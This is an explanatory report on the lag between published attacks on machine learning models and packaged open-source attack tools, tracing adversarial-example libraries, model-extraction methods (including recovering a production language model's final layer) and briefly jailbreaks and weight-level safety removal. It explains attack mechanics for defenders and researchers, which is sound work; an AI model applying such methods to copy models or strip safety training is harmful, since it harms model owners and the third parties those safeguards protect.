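# How quickly published attacks on machine learning models become packaged open-source tools

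## What is being timed: attacks, tools and lags

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning models and defences against them. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. An attack is a method for making such a model err, leak information or act against its developer's restrictions. Researchers usually publish attacks as academic papers, which are not much use to people who can't follow the mathematics or write the code. Some attacks later appear in software that a person with modest skills can install and run. This delay matters to defenders because it is roughly how long they have before people without expertise can use an attack.

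### Five kinds of attack

Attacks differ in how much access to a model they need. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates query access from model control. With query access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer of an online service can. With model control, the attacker can change the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Between the two, an attacker can read the parameters but not change them.

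An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misread it. The standard example is a stop sign that a car's vision system takes for a speed limit sign. Access to the model's parameters helps an attacker find the smallest change that works, but query access can be enough. An example built against one model can also fool another. The harm falls on those who rely on the model's output, in this case the people in and around the car.

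**Model extraction** copies a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. This most obviously harms the company that paid for the training. Vassilev and colleagues point out that extraction is also often a step towards stronger attacks, because a copy gives the attacker the knowledge of the model's internals that those attacks need.

**Membership inference** is an attack that determines whether a given record was in a model's training data. Most versions require only the ability to query the model. The people in the data are the ones harmed. For example, if a hospital trained a model on patients with a rare disease, showing that someone's record was in the training set comes close to revealing their diagnosis.

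A **jailbreak** is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker needs only query access, often through an ordinary chat window. The victims are mostly third parties, such as people the attacker intends to use the answer to defraud. Jailbreaks tend to circulate as part of a jailbreak corpus, which is a published collection of jailbreak prompts or of harmful requests for testing refusals.

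**Weight-level safety removal** changes the parameters of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, so that it stops refusing requests. It requires model control, which anyone who downloads the model has. The victims are the same as with a jailbreak, but the attacker doesn't have to trick the model again for each request. Vassilev and colleagues call the version that uses further training "fine-tuning circumvention". They also count access to companies' paid fine-tuning services as model control, so model control isn't limited to open-weight models.

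### From idea to use

An attack is first described in a paper. The authors may also release author code, the research code behind their results, which often works on little besides the models and data in the paper. The authors or someone else may then rewrite the attack as a module in a library, a collection of shared code with a common way of calling everything in it. Library users still have to write a short program, while users of a one-command tool only have to name a model and an attack. Library modules and one-command tools both count as packaged tools, provided that they are maintained, documented and able to run the attack on a model of the user's choice.

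Ready-made artefacts and hosted services go further than packaged tools by sparing the user from running an attack. A ready-made artefact is the product of an attack, such as a list of prompts or a modified model to download. A hosted service runs the attack on someone else's computers and returns the result.

Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, drew up a scale much like this one. It covers the misuse of machine learning applications, such as generators of fake text and video, rather than attacks on models, but the grades carry over fairly well. The eight grades, from lowest to highest, are an idea, a concept paper, pseudo code (an outline of a program in near-plain language), a detailed paper, the training data, the trained models, the source code and a ready-made product. The less researchers share, the more expertise an outsider needs to reproduce the result.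 Some conditions are separate from the grade, such as the cost of the hardware, whether the code has comments and whether it comes with the researchers' settings. Hagendorff uses "deskilling" to mean a gradual fall in the knowledge a user needs as software bundles and how-to manuals appear. One of his examples is FakeApp, a program with which anyone could make deepfakes.

The scale has two problems when used to time attacks. It has a single grade for source code, although turning a paper's scripts into a documented library can take months of work. It also ranks source code above trained models. For weight-level safety removal, that order should be reversed, because someone who could never get the code to run can still download the finished model. This is a good reason to time artefacts separately from tools.

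Many attacks never seem to reach the stage of usable author code. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language-processing models. They found no usable public code for 36 per cent of the papers, because none had been released, the link was dead, or the repository (the online folder that holds a project's code) was empty. The sample includes papers on defences, so the rate for attacks alone may differ.

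Fewer attacks still seem to reach the next step and become packaged tools. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for tools that test how models hold up under attack and other stress. They started with 11 tools, then screened 334 other candidates and kept 17 of those. The discards included tutorials, duplicates and unrelated software as well as code tied to a single paper, so 17 in 334 doesn't measure how often attacks get packaged. To be included, a tool had to be reusable software, not only experimental scripts, with documentation good enough to show what it does. That rule is close to the line between a packaged tool and author code.

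### Tool lag and artefact lag

Tool lag is the time from an attack's first public description to the first packaged tool that includes it. Artefact lag starts at the same moment and ends with the first widely available ready-made artefact. Written out:

$$L_{\text{tool}} = t_{\text{tool}} - t_{\text{description}}, \qquad L_{\text{artefact}} = t_{\text{artefact}} - t_{\text{description}}$$

Nearly all the difficulty in measuring a lag lies in choosing its start and end dates. For example, suppose an invented jailbreak method first appears in a forum post in January 2021, and a list of prompts based on it spreads in March. In May some researchers post a preprint (a paper put online before peer review), and in June they release their code. A volunteer opens a repository for a tool in September. The researchers present the paper at a conference in December. In March 2022 the volunteer publishes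 the first documented release that runs the attack on any model, and a one-command version follows in November 2022. The table gives the lag in months for each choice of start and end.

| End date | From the forum post (January 2021) | From the preprint (May 2021) | From the conference (December 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt list spreads (March 2021) | 2 | −2 | −9 |
| Author code (June 2021) | 5 | 1 | −6 |
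| Tool's repository opens (September 2021) | 8 | 4 | −3 |
| First documented release (March 2022) | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| One-command version (November 2022) | 22 | 18 | 11 |

Every cell is for the same attack, but the lag ranges from minus nine months to 22 months. Under the definitions above, the tool lag is 14 months and the artefact lag is two months. Someone who worked only from conference proceedings would put the tool lag at three months and conclude that packaging happens very fast.

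Ordinary software security has this problem on a large scale. CVE, a public catalogue of known software flaws, records the date each flaw received its identifier and the later date its entry became public. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) puts the median gap at 51 days. The mean is higher, at 162 days, because some entries wait for years (the longest took about 17). Anyone who times how fast attackers exploit flaws has to choose one of these dates, and the choice can easily change the result by more than the lag being measured.

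### Ways to get the number wrong

If an attack was published three years ago and still has no packaged tool, its tool lag is known only to exceed three years. Statisticians call such a case right-censored. Leaving these cases out because they have no exact lag makes packaging look much faster than it is.

The distortion can be large. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) followed 75,807 software flaws over six years and found public exploits (working code that takes advantage of a flaw) for 3,164 of them, about 4 per cent. Among those 3,164, the median wait for an exploit was two days and the mean was 91 days. The two-day figure describes the typical wait only for flaws that had a public exploit. The study cannot give a median for all the flaws, because the great majority had no public exploit when it ended.

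The same confusion probably explains a much higher figure. *Vulnerability Forecasting* repeats a claim by a researcher at the security company Palo Alto Networks that 80 per cent of catalogued flaws have a public exploit, which appears on average 23 days before the catalogue entry. This is hard to reconcile with 4 per cent, unless the 80 per cent refers only to flaws that have an exploit.

There is a standard way to keep the censored cases in, the Kaplan-Meier estimator. It gives the share of attacks still without a tool at age $t$:

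$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of attacks that get their first tool at age $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number that had reached that age without one. Suppose three of five attacks got tools after 6, 12 and 30 months, and the other two have none and are now 18 and 48 months old. At 6 months one of the five gets a tool, which leaves 80 per cent without one. At 12 months one of the remaining four does, which leaves 60 per cent. By 30 months the 18-month-old attack has dropped out of the count, so one of two gets a tool and the estimate falls to 30 per cent. The median lag is the age at which the estimate first drops to half or below, which is 30 months here, compared with a median of 12 months for the three packaged attacks alone.

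The curve is reliable only if attacks published in different years are packaged at about the same pace. If packaging has sped up, the newest attacks are both the fastest to be packaged and the ones with the least follow-up, so the curve will be misleading.

Starting from well-known tools and working back to the papers similarly distorts the measured lags. A well-known library contains attacks that many people wanted to run, and those were probably packaged early. Attacks that nobody packaged are never counted, so the lags come out too short. The sample that Owotogbe and colleagues gathered leans this way because they began with established tools and their repository search kept at most the ten most-starred results for each term (stars are GitHub's version of a bookmark), which was reasonable for their purposes. The lag for a single attack can also come out too long if an obscure package included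 the attack before the well-known library did.

The date of a repository's first commit, its first saved change, is easy to look up but can also be misleading, because that commit may contain only an empty template. In the invented case above, it came six months before a release that anyone could use. The error can be much larger for big libraries. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library that came out of IBM, had its first commit in 2017, and Owotogbe and colleagues count 74 attacks in it. Measured to that first commit, the lag for an attack from 2020 would be about minus three years, which is meaningless. The date to use is that of the first documented release containing the attack.

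Other negative lags are real, because people sometimes use a trick before any researcher writes it up. Uncensored chat models, for example, were in circulation before the main paper on removing refusals, so the lag is negative when counted from that paper. A lag can't be negative when counted from the first public description of any kind, because releasing a working tool or model already shows publicly that the thing can be done. The forum column in the table therefore has no minus signs. A negative figure is still worth giving if its start date is included, since it shows that the paper recorded an existing practice.

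Attackers of ordinary software are often early in this sense. *SoK* (2026), a review of what language models can do in software vulnerability research, reports that in every year since 2022, between 24 and 30 per cent of listed attacks came on or before the day the flaw was publicly recorded. The review also notes that Mandiant, a security firm, reports that the time to exploit has turned negative, while VulnCheck, another security firm, finds no change in the share of flaws that attackers exploit by the day of disclosure. Both could be right, because a few very early attacks can bring an average below zero without changing the share.

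### What others have measured

A small search found no study that times attacks on machine learning models from first description to packaged tool, though one may exist. For jailbreaks, *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) states that engineers who add new attacks to shared testing frameworks by hand do so "weeks or months after publication", but it offers this as background, not as a measurement.

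The closest thing to a ready dataset is probably the catalogue by Fazelnia, Okutan and Mirakhorli (2022) in *Supporting AI/ML Security Workers through an Adversarial Techniques, Tools, and Common Knowledge*. They drew 102 attacks and 105 tools from 860 papers and linked the attacks to the tools that can carry them out. The fields they describe include the attacker's knowledge, the type of violation and whether a tool is public, but not dates. Lags could be calculated if each row had a date for the attack and a date for the tool, but the catalogue would still miss much of the practice outside academia because they searched only two databases of peer-reviewed papers.

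Owotogbe and colleagues work with dates and censoring, but they time what happens after a tool exists. They treated a project as inactive once it had gone 180 days without a commit. By that rule, the median tool lasted 40.63 months, and only five of the 28 were active in January 2026. They note that inactive software may still run well. Still, their result is a reason to read a tool lag narrowly, as the time until an attack first became easy to run. The attack may not have stayed easy to run, because the frameworks a tool depends on keep changing.

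*SoK* measures another related lag, the time between the first AI system to reach a given level of skill with software flaws and the first public or open-weight system to match it. For finding and validating flaws at expert level, public systems took about nine months and open-weight models about a year. These figures describe the spread of a general ability, not the packaging of a particular attack. The review also gives the range that results when the earliest source at either end is set aside. This practice is worth copying because it shows whether an estimate depends on a single doubtful forum post or repository.

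Without a direct study, the lags for the five kinds of attack have to come from the dates of individual papers and repositories. Five histories are far too few for a survival curve. They are also biased towards short lags, because an attack that nobody ever packaged leaves much less of a record.

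## Adversarial examples: from the first papers to general libraries

The history of adversarial examples is the longest of the five and includes the most tools. Its start date is disputable because the oldest library may have gone online before the paper usually credited with the discovery.

### The first attacks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a preprint posted on 21 December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that an image-recognition network can misread a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. The same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures. The attack used an optimisation method called L-BFGS to search for the smallest harmful change to each picture, and people still call it the L-BFGS attack. The search was too slow to be practical for producing altered pictures in bulk.

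A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $J$ is the error that training is meant to reduce. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel would increase the error. The method keeps only the direction and moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$. The resulting change to the picture is $\eta$.

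The attack changes each pixel only slightly, but a picture has thousands of pixels, and the changes all push the model's output in the same direction. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the size of the picture even if $\epsilon$ stays fixed. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks are close enough to linear to have the same weakness. One of their networks misread 89.4 per cent of the altered handwritten digits. When they trained the same kind of network on altered digits as well, the error rate fell to 17.9 per cent. This training needs a constant supply of adversarial examples, so defenders also had a reason to want the attack in reusable form.

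The idea of using a gradient to fool a model slightly predates both papers. Corona, Biggio and Maiorca (2016), in *AdversariaLib*, describe a library built around a gradient attack that Biggio and others published in 2013. The attack helps inputs such as spam evade a filter trained to catch them. They call the library the first open-source one for testing machine learning against carefully targeted attacks. The project's download page, SourceForge's *AdversariaLib* (2013), gives a registration date of 1 August 2013, nearly five months before the L-BFGS preprint. Working code may not have been available that day, so the exact lag for this attack is unknown, but it may have been close to zero.

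AdversariaLib had little visible influence on what came next. In late 2016 its list of implemented attacks still contained only that one. It ran on general-purpose machine learning software, not on the frameworks people used to build large image networks, which is probably why other tools implemented the attacks on those networks.

### The general libraries

CleverHans was the first well-known library for attacks on deep networks. According to its release notes (cleverhans-lab, *Releases*), the first public version came out on 19 September 2016 and contained only the fast gradient sign method and a tutorial. The library's two lead developers were Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, who was then at Pennsylvania State University.

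The stated purpose of the general libraries was to help defenders. The technical report *cleverhans v0.1* (2016) explains that a model that scores well against home-made attack code may be robust, or the code may be weak. The only way to compare two defences fairly is to run the same implementation of an attack against both.

Few other tools were available at the time. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) has an appendix of open-source software that includes CleverHans, AdversariaLib, a small program for fooling text classifiers, a set of attacks on one older type of model, and deep-pwning, which its maker advertised as a machine learning counterpart to the hacking toolkit Metasploit.

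Foolbox followed in July 2017. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) complained that the code for most known attacks was either unavailable or tied to one framework, and that implementations of the same attack varied too much to compare. Their library covered more than 15 attacks, worked with six frameworks, and automatically tuned many of the attacks' settings. The tuning matters for deskilling because choosing those settings was one of the things that had required understanding the paper behind each attack.

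IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox had its first commit in 2017 and launched in April 2018. In *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, a post about the August 2018 release, IBM Research wrote that the main difference from similar projects was the focus on defence. The Toolbox has since grown beyond adversarial examples and now has modules for model extraction and membership inference.

Microsoft's Counterfit, a command-line program, dates from 2021. Once someone has connected a model to it, a user can attack the model by typing commands instead of writing code. Most of its attacks come from earlier libraries, and wrapping existing attacks is far less work than writing them. That would explain why, in the data Owotogbe and colleagues collected, Counterfit has 82 attacks after 64 commits while the Toolbox has 74 after 13,057. Counterfit appeared between seven and eight years after the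 L-BFGS preprint.

These are all public release dates, and a tool can be in private use long before its release. The developers of another library, described in *secml* (2019), open-sourced its code in August 2019, when the project was more than five years old. The lag before public release therefore measures how long it took until outsiders could easily run an attack, which may be years after the first group could.

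### How long individual attacks waited

Five more attacks can be dated well enough to compare with the first two. The saliency map attack, which changes only the few pixels that matter most, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, both date from November 2015, according to the preprint identifiers in the attack list on PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page. In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced stronger attacks that defeated a defence called defensive distillation. In December 2017, the makers of Foolbox published the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It needs only the model's final decision, not its parameters or confidence scores. The last is AutoAttack, from March 2020.

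| Attack | First description | First dated tool | Tool lag in months | Months of that lag before CleverHans existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS attack | December 2013 | Foolbox, July 2017 to March 2018 | 43–51 | 33 |
| Fast gradient sign method | December 2014 | CleverHans, September 2016 | 21 | 21 |
| Saliency map attack | November 2015 | CleverHans v1.0.0, November 2016 | 12 | 10 |
| DeepFool | November 2015 | Foolbox, July 2017 to March 2018 | 20–28 | 10 |
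| Carlini-Wagner attack | August 2016 | CleverHans v2.0.0, August 2017 | 12 | 1 |
| Boundary Attack | December 2017 | Foolbox, by March 2018 | 0–3 | 0 |
| AutoAttack | March 2020 | Its authors' own package, 2020 | 0–9 | 0 |

The Foolbox entries are ranges because its technical report first appeared in July 2017, but the current version, which lists the attacks, dates from March 2018. The AutoAttack entry is a range because its repository is dated only to the year, although the true lag is probably near zero. Any of the longer lags could be shorter if there was an obscure earlier package.

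Lags clearly fell, from years to about a year and then to almost nothing, but much of the early delay came from waiting for a suitable library to exist. The last column separates out this wait. After September 2016, the L-BFGS attack and DeepFool each took another 10 to 18 months to be added, the Carlini-Wagner attack took 11 months and the saliency map attack took only two. With so few cases, it's hard to see a trend. It is safer to conclude that building the first library took a long time and that adding an attack to an existing one took from a couple of months to a year and a half.

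The authors' involvement seems to matter too. Papernot was the lead author of the saliency map paper and a lead developer of CleverHans, and Nicholas Carlini became one of the library's largest contributors. The Boundary Attack went into its authors' own library, Foolbox, which has the reference implementation. Of the attacks that had to wait after September 2016, DeepFool and the L-BFGS attack took the longest to be added, and they are also the ones with no obvious champion among the developers of the library they were added to.

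The fast gradient sign method doesn't fit this pattern. Goodfellow co-wrote the paper but took 21 months to package the method, possibly because it was too simple to need packaging. Anyone who could train a network could write it in a few lines. If so, defenders had less protection during those 21 months than the lag suggests, at least against people with some training.

With AutoAttack, by contrast, making the attack easy to run was a large part of the research. The most popular attack at the time, projected gradient descent, repeats small gradient steps whose size the user must choose. A poor choice makes the attack fail, so a weak defence looks strong. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced a version that adjusts its step size according to its progress. They ran it with two different measures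 of error and combined the results with two existing attacks of other types, producing an ensemble with no settings for the user to choose.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers that had proposed defences. In all but one or two cases, depending on the version, it found lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 per cent. They proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence, and researchers largely adopted it. By 2022 a public leaderboard called RobustBench had used AutoAttack to score more than 120 defended models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), a paper that automates the choice of attacks to combine.

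IBM added the basic iterative method, a repeated form of the fast gradient sign method, to its Toolbox in August 2018, 25 months after the preprint. But Foolbox already had essentially the same attack under the name "iterative gradient sign attack", so a search by name alone would overstate the lag.

The 12-month lag for the saliency map attack applies only to small images. The search for the best pair of pixels took so much computation that the attack was impractical on high-resolution images. IBM Research reported in the same August release that a shortcut in the calculation had made such attacks possible for the first time, so the lag for realistic photographs was closer to 33 months.

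### A census of the tools

The August 2026 study by Owotogbe and colleagues gives the best overall picture of these tools, based on the 28 it collected. The number of new tools rose from 2016, peaked in 2019 and stayed below that peak through 2025. Universities produced 22 of the 28, companies produced five and an individual produced one. Eight had no associated research paper, so someone who searched only the academic literature could miss more than a quarter of the tools.

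Evasion attacks, the category that covers adversarial examples, made up 89.1 per cent of the attacks these tools support. Poisoning (corrupting the training data), backdoors and model extraction made up most of the rest. The same well-known evasion attacks appear in many libraries, which may inflate their share somewhat, but the imbalance is too large for repetition alone to explain. Nearly half the tools target deep learning models in general, and only three target large language models.

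On 21 January 2026, five tools were still active, 22 were inactive and one had been archived by its owner. The study gives the median time to inactivity as 40.63 months in most places, but as 34.7 months in one paragraph. The difference is almost exactly the 180-day waiting period, so the lower figure probably measures the time to the last commit and the higher one the time to the end of the wait. On the main estimate, a tool has a 92 per cent chance of still being active after one year and 30 per cent after five.

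The count of five active tools slightly overstates how often tools stay active, because three of them started in 2023 or later and have had little time to become inactive. Of the 20 tools that began before 2023, only IBM's Toolbox and a library for testing malware detectors were still active. CleverHans, Foolbox, Counterfit and AutoAttack were all inactive.

The study could easily have missed software that its makers describe as a privacy audit or a safety test for chatbots. Its 43 search terms came from the descriptions and code of the 11 tools it started with, all of which were robustness tools, and it searched only for Python projects. The 89.1 per cent figure therefore applies to robustness tools and does not show that hardly anyone packages privacy attacks or jailbreaks.

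The survival curve also provides no information about tool lag, because it could be the same whether tools appeared within a week of every paper or took five years.

### Why tools decay

Attack libraries depend on software that other people keep changing. CleverHans started out on TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, and also supported an older one, Theano. Its developers dropped Theano in 2017. In 2021 they dropped the first generation of TensorFlow, for which they had written most of the early attacks, and moved the old code to a separate folder. The attacks were still sound, but they no longer ran on the software people were using, so someone had to rewrite each one for the new frameworks.

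Owotogbe and colleagues found the same kind of work throughout their sample. Issues and proposed code changes that mentioned an API, the interface through which programs call each other, took a mean of 54 days to close. The median was only about five days, so most closed quickly and a few took much longer. Cases involving backward compatibility took a median of 33 days, though there were only 15 of them.

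This work earns little academic credit. The study suggests that development often follows the cycle of a paper or a grant and slows down afterwards. It can also depend on a few people. Goodfellow and Papernot made about half of the 2,476 commits to CleverHans, according to the contributor counts on its Ecosyste.ms page. The library later passed to a university group in Toronto, and by the time of that snapshot it had gone a year without a commit. Its front page still described it as under continual development, but the latest setup listed there as tested used Python 3.6 and a version of TensorFlow from 2020. People or automated systems were still downloading it about 1,700 times a month.

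Even a maintained library may not implement an attack exactly as documented. The first version of CleverHans had a bug that weakened its adversarial examples, which its developers fixed two months later. When version 3.0.0 made many of the attacks stronger, they warned users not to compare new results with old ones. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native* lists a fix for a Foolbox attack that was named after the Adam optimisation method but had not been using it.

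"Available" can mean that a tool's code is still online, that it installs on a current computer, that it connects to a current model, or that it works as well as the paper reported. CleverHans is still online, but whether it is available in the other senses depends on the attack and the model. A patient user can often get old code to install by recreating its original software setup, but an old framework often can't load a new model, and fixing that takes the sort of skill that packaged tools are supposed to make unnecessary.

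The well-known attacks have stayed easy to run because several libraries include them. IBM's Toolbox was still active in January 2026 and includes at least five of the seven attacks in the table, so the decline of CleverHans and Foolbox has made very little difference to attackers. An attack that exists in only one neglected library is much closer to having no working package, unless someone repairs the code or has an AI agent rebuild the attack from the paper. Even the well-known attacks now depend heavily on the Toolbox, and work on it has slowed. Its maintainers closed 296 of the changes that contributors proposed in 2021, compared with 60 of those proposed in 2024.

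## Model extraction: an early attack with few general tools

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, came out in September 2016, the same month as CleverHans. It showed that customers of commercial prediction services could copy the models they were paying to use. Amazon, BigML and other companies let people upload data, train a model on it and query the model over the internet. Google and BigML also let a model's owner charge other users for each query, and a user who reconstructed the model would no longer have to pay for predictions.

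Learning theorists had studied how to reconstruct a model from its yes-or-no answers before 2016, and one of the 2016 attacks extends an older algorithm by Lowd and Meek. But there had been little practical work, so September 2016 is a reasonable start date for extraction as a threat to real services. Counting from the older theory would make the lags below longer.

### How to copy a simple model exactly

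A linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant:

$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_d x_d + b$$

With $d$ inputs, the model has $d$ weights and one constant, or $d+1$ unknowns. Each query that returns the raw score $s$ gives one equation, so $d+1$ independent queries are enough to solve for all of them.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income and debt, both in thousands of dollars. The model has three unknowns, a constant and a weight for each input. An applicant with no income and no debt scores 300, so the constant is 300. Raising the income to 1 gives a score of 304, so the weight on income is 4. A debt of 1 with no income gives 298, so the weight on debt is −2. These three answers are enough to copy the model. For an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 20, both the copy and the lender's model give 300 + 200 − 40 = 460. The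 queries have to be independent. Asking about an income of 2 with no debt, for example, would add nothing, because the first two answers already imply a score of 308.

Many services returned a probability instead of a raw score. In logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no predictions, the probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. An attacker can recover the raw score with $s = \ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)$ and then solve the same equations.

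Tramèr and colleagues tested their attacks on models they had trained in their own accounts. One Amazon model, which read handwritten digits, took 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy. Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of questions, have no equations to solve, so the attack used the confidence value attached to each answer to identify the input's path through the tree. The larger of two BigML trees took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. At the prices BigML users paid, that many queries would have cost between 40 cents and $20. The Amazon and BigML copies all agreed with the originals on every input tested.

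The obvious defence is to return only the answer and withhold the confidence value. Tramèr and colleagues found that they could still match several types of model on more than 99 per cent of possible inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries. At the same speed, 100 times the 650 queries used for the digit model would take only about two hours.

The researchers told the affected services in February 2016 and released their code with the paper, so anyone with some programming skill could study a working attack. Vendors took about seven years to name model extraction in their disclosure policies.

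### The first packaged tools

The first extraction attacks in a well-known general library seem to be the two in version 1.1.0 of IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Trusted-AI, the group that hosts the Toolbox on GitHub, lists both in its release notes, *ART 1.1.0*. Copycat CNN trains a new image classifier on the target model's outputs. Functionally Equivalent Extraction is meant to produce an exact copy, but works only on a neural network with two layers of a particular kind. The release also included defences, such as adding random noise to a model's outputs. The next version added a third extraction attack, KnockoffNets, according to Trusted-AI's *ART 1.2.0*.

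Version 1.1.0 is hard to date exactly. It came after version 0.10.0, which was uploaded to PyPI on 13 July 2019, and an April 2025 copy of the release notes lists it as five years old. Both are consistent with a release between July 2019 and April 2020, which puts the first extraction modules 34 to 43 months after the 2016 paper. IBM Research presented extraction as a newly added threat when it announced version 1.4 in the second half of 2020. Measuring to that announcement instead gives a lag of 46 to 51 months.

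The lack of a suitable library caused much of the early delay in packaging adversarial example attacks, but it can't be the main reason for the delay with model extraction. CleverHans was available from the start and the Toolbox from April 2018, yet by version 1.0.1 the Toolbox had 18 evasion attacks and none for extraction.

A dedicated tool followed in October 2020, 49 months after the 2016 paper. Trail of Bits' *PrivacyRaven Has Left the Nest* (2020) announced a Python library for model extraction and membership inference, which an intern at the security company had built over the summer. The library needed only the target's final answers, without confidence values, and could launch an attack in fewer than 15 lines of code. Trail of Bits' *PrivacyRaven* (2021) describes another intern's work extending it the following year, but the company's current page for the tool, also titled *PrivacyRaven*,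 lists the project as on hiatus.

Neither tool's announcement mentions the equation-solving attack from 2016. Like the fast gradient sign method, the attack may have been too simple to need packaging, since standard numerical software can solve linear equations.

### Part of a production language model

For years, exact extraction worked only on small models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to recover precise parameters from large language models in commercial use. They recovered the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next:

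$$\text{scores} = W \cdot g(p)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $g(p)$ is the internal state, a list of $h$ numbers, and $W$ is the final layer. A model may have 100,000 possible tokens but an internal state of only a few thousand numbers. If $h$ is 2,048, the scores for any 2,049 prompts must contain some redundancy, like the redundant query to the lender. Counting the independent sets of scores therefore reveals $h$, the model's width, which roughly indicates its overall size.

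The same scores reveal $W$, except for an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. This ambiguity is unavoidable because changes elsewhere in the model can cancel out a change to $W$, leaving every answer the same. The attack doesn't extend to the preceding layer because the steps before the final one are not linear.

OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models and confirmed that the widths were correct.

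| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

To protect the weights, Carlini and colleagues chose not to copy the layers that the estimates are for. OpenAI asked them not to publish the two missing widths.

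The attack depended on two optional features of the services. One returned the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other let users make chosen tokens more or less likely. Together they revealed the full set of scores. According to the researchers' blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023. They had a working attack in November and notified vendors in December. After a standard 90-day wait, Google changed its service, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The paper came out later that month. Both companies restricted the use of the two features together, which makes the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered the feature for adjusting token probabilities, so its models were not vulnerable.

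Code for the attack in *Stealing Part of a Language Model* is public. A GitHub user, sramshetty, published an unofficial version and later noted that the researchers had since released their own. The unofficial version estimated the width of Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model, at 4,095, one less than the true figure. But it has no packaged release, and sramshetty had not tested some of the methods for recovering scores, so it is closer to author code than to a packaged tool.

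| Attack | First description | First packaged tool | Tool lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction of any kind | September 2016 | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox 1.1.0, July 2019 to April 2020 | 34–43 |
| Solving equations for a simple model | September 2016 | None found | More than 120 |
| Copying a language model's final layer | March 2024 | None found | More than 30 |

The last two lags are right-censored. The lag for the final-layer attack is a poor indicator of the danger to OpenAI and Google, because they had changed their services before anyone could package the published method.

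### Copying by distillation

A copy of a language model can be a useful, cheap substitute if it does the same work about as well as the original, even if its parameters differ. The usual way to make one is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) points out that the same task has a legitimate use, transferring what a large model has learned to a smaller one. Distillation counts as extraction when the original model's owner hasn't agreed to it.

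In early 2024, Carlini and colleagues thought distilling someone else's model was generally no cheaper than training your own. They ended their paper by asking whether exact attacks posed any greater threat than distillation already did. Since then, developers have complained mostly about distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had seen signs the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, and in 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. These accusations come from competitors, and outsiders can't easily check them. If they are true, the 2024 judgement about cost no longer holds for the strongest models, probably because those models have become so expensive to develop from scratch.

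Packaged extraction tools probably played little part. PrivacyRaven divides extraction into generating inputs, training a substitute on the target's answers and, optionally, retraining it on better-chosen inputs. Any company that builds language models already has software for all of this. PrivacyRaven was also designed for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, and would need substantial changes to copy a model that writes text. An extraction library also doesn't help with the harder part of a large operation, which is getting enough access to collect the answers before the provider notices.

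Distillation can still produce a ready-made artefact. DeepSeek releases the parameters of its models, so if the accusations of distillation against it are true, anyone can download a partial copy of a proprietary model's abilities without querying the original. The artefact lag is hard to measure because a finished model has no reliable record of which models' outputs it was trained on.

### Why there are so few tools

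When it launched PrivacyRaven, Trail of Bits explained the shortage of general tools by saying that extraction methods have too little in common. This is convincing for exact attacks, because linear models, decision trees, two-layer networks and the final layer of a language model each need a different method. The language model method also depends on which features a service offers. The explanation is less convincing for approximate copying, because PrivacyRaven's three phases cover most such published attacks, and an intern built the first version in a summer.

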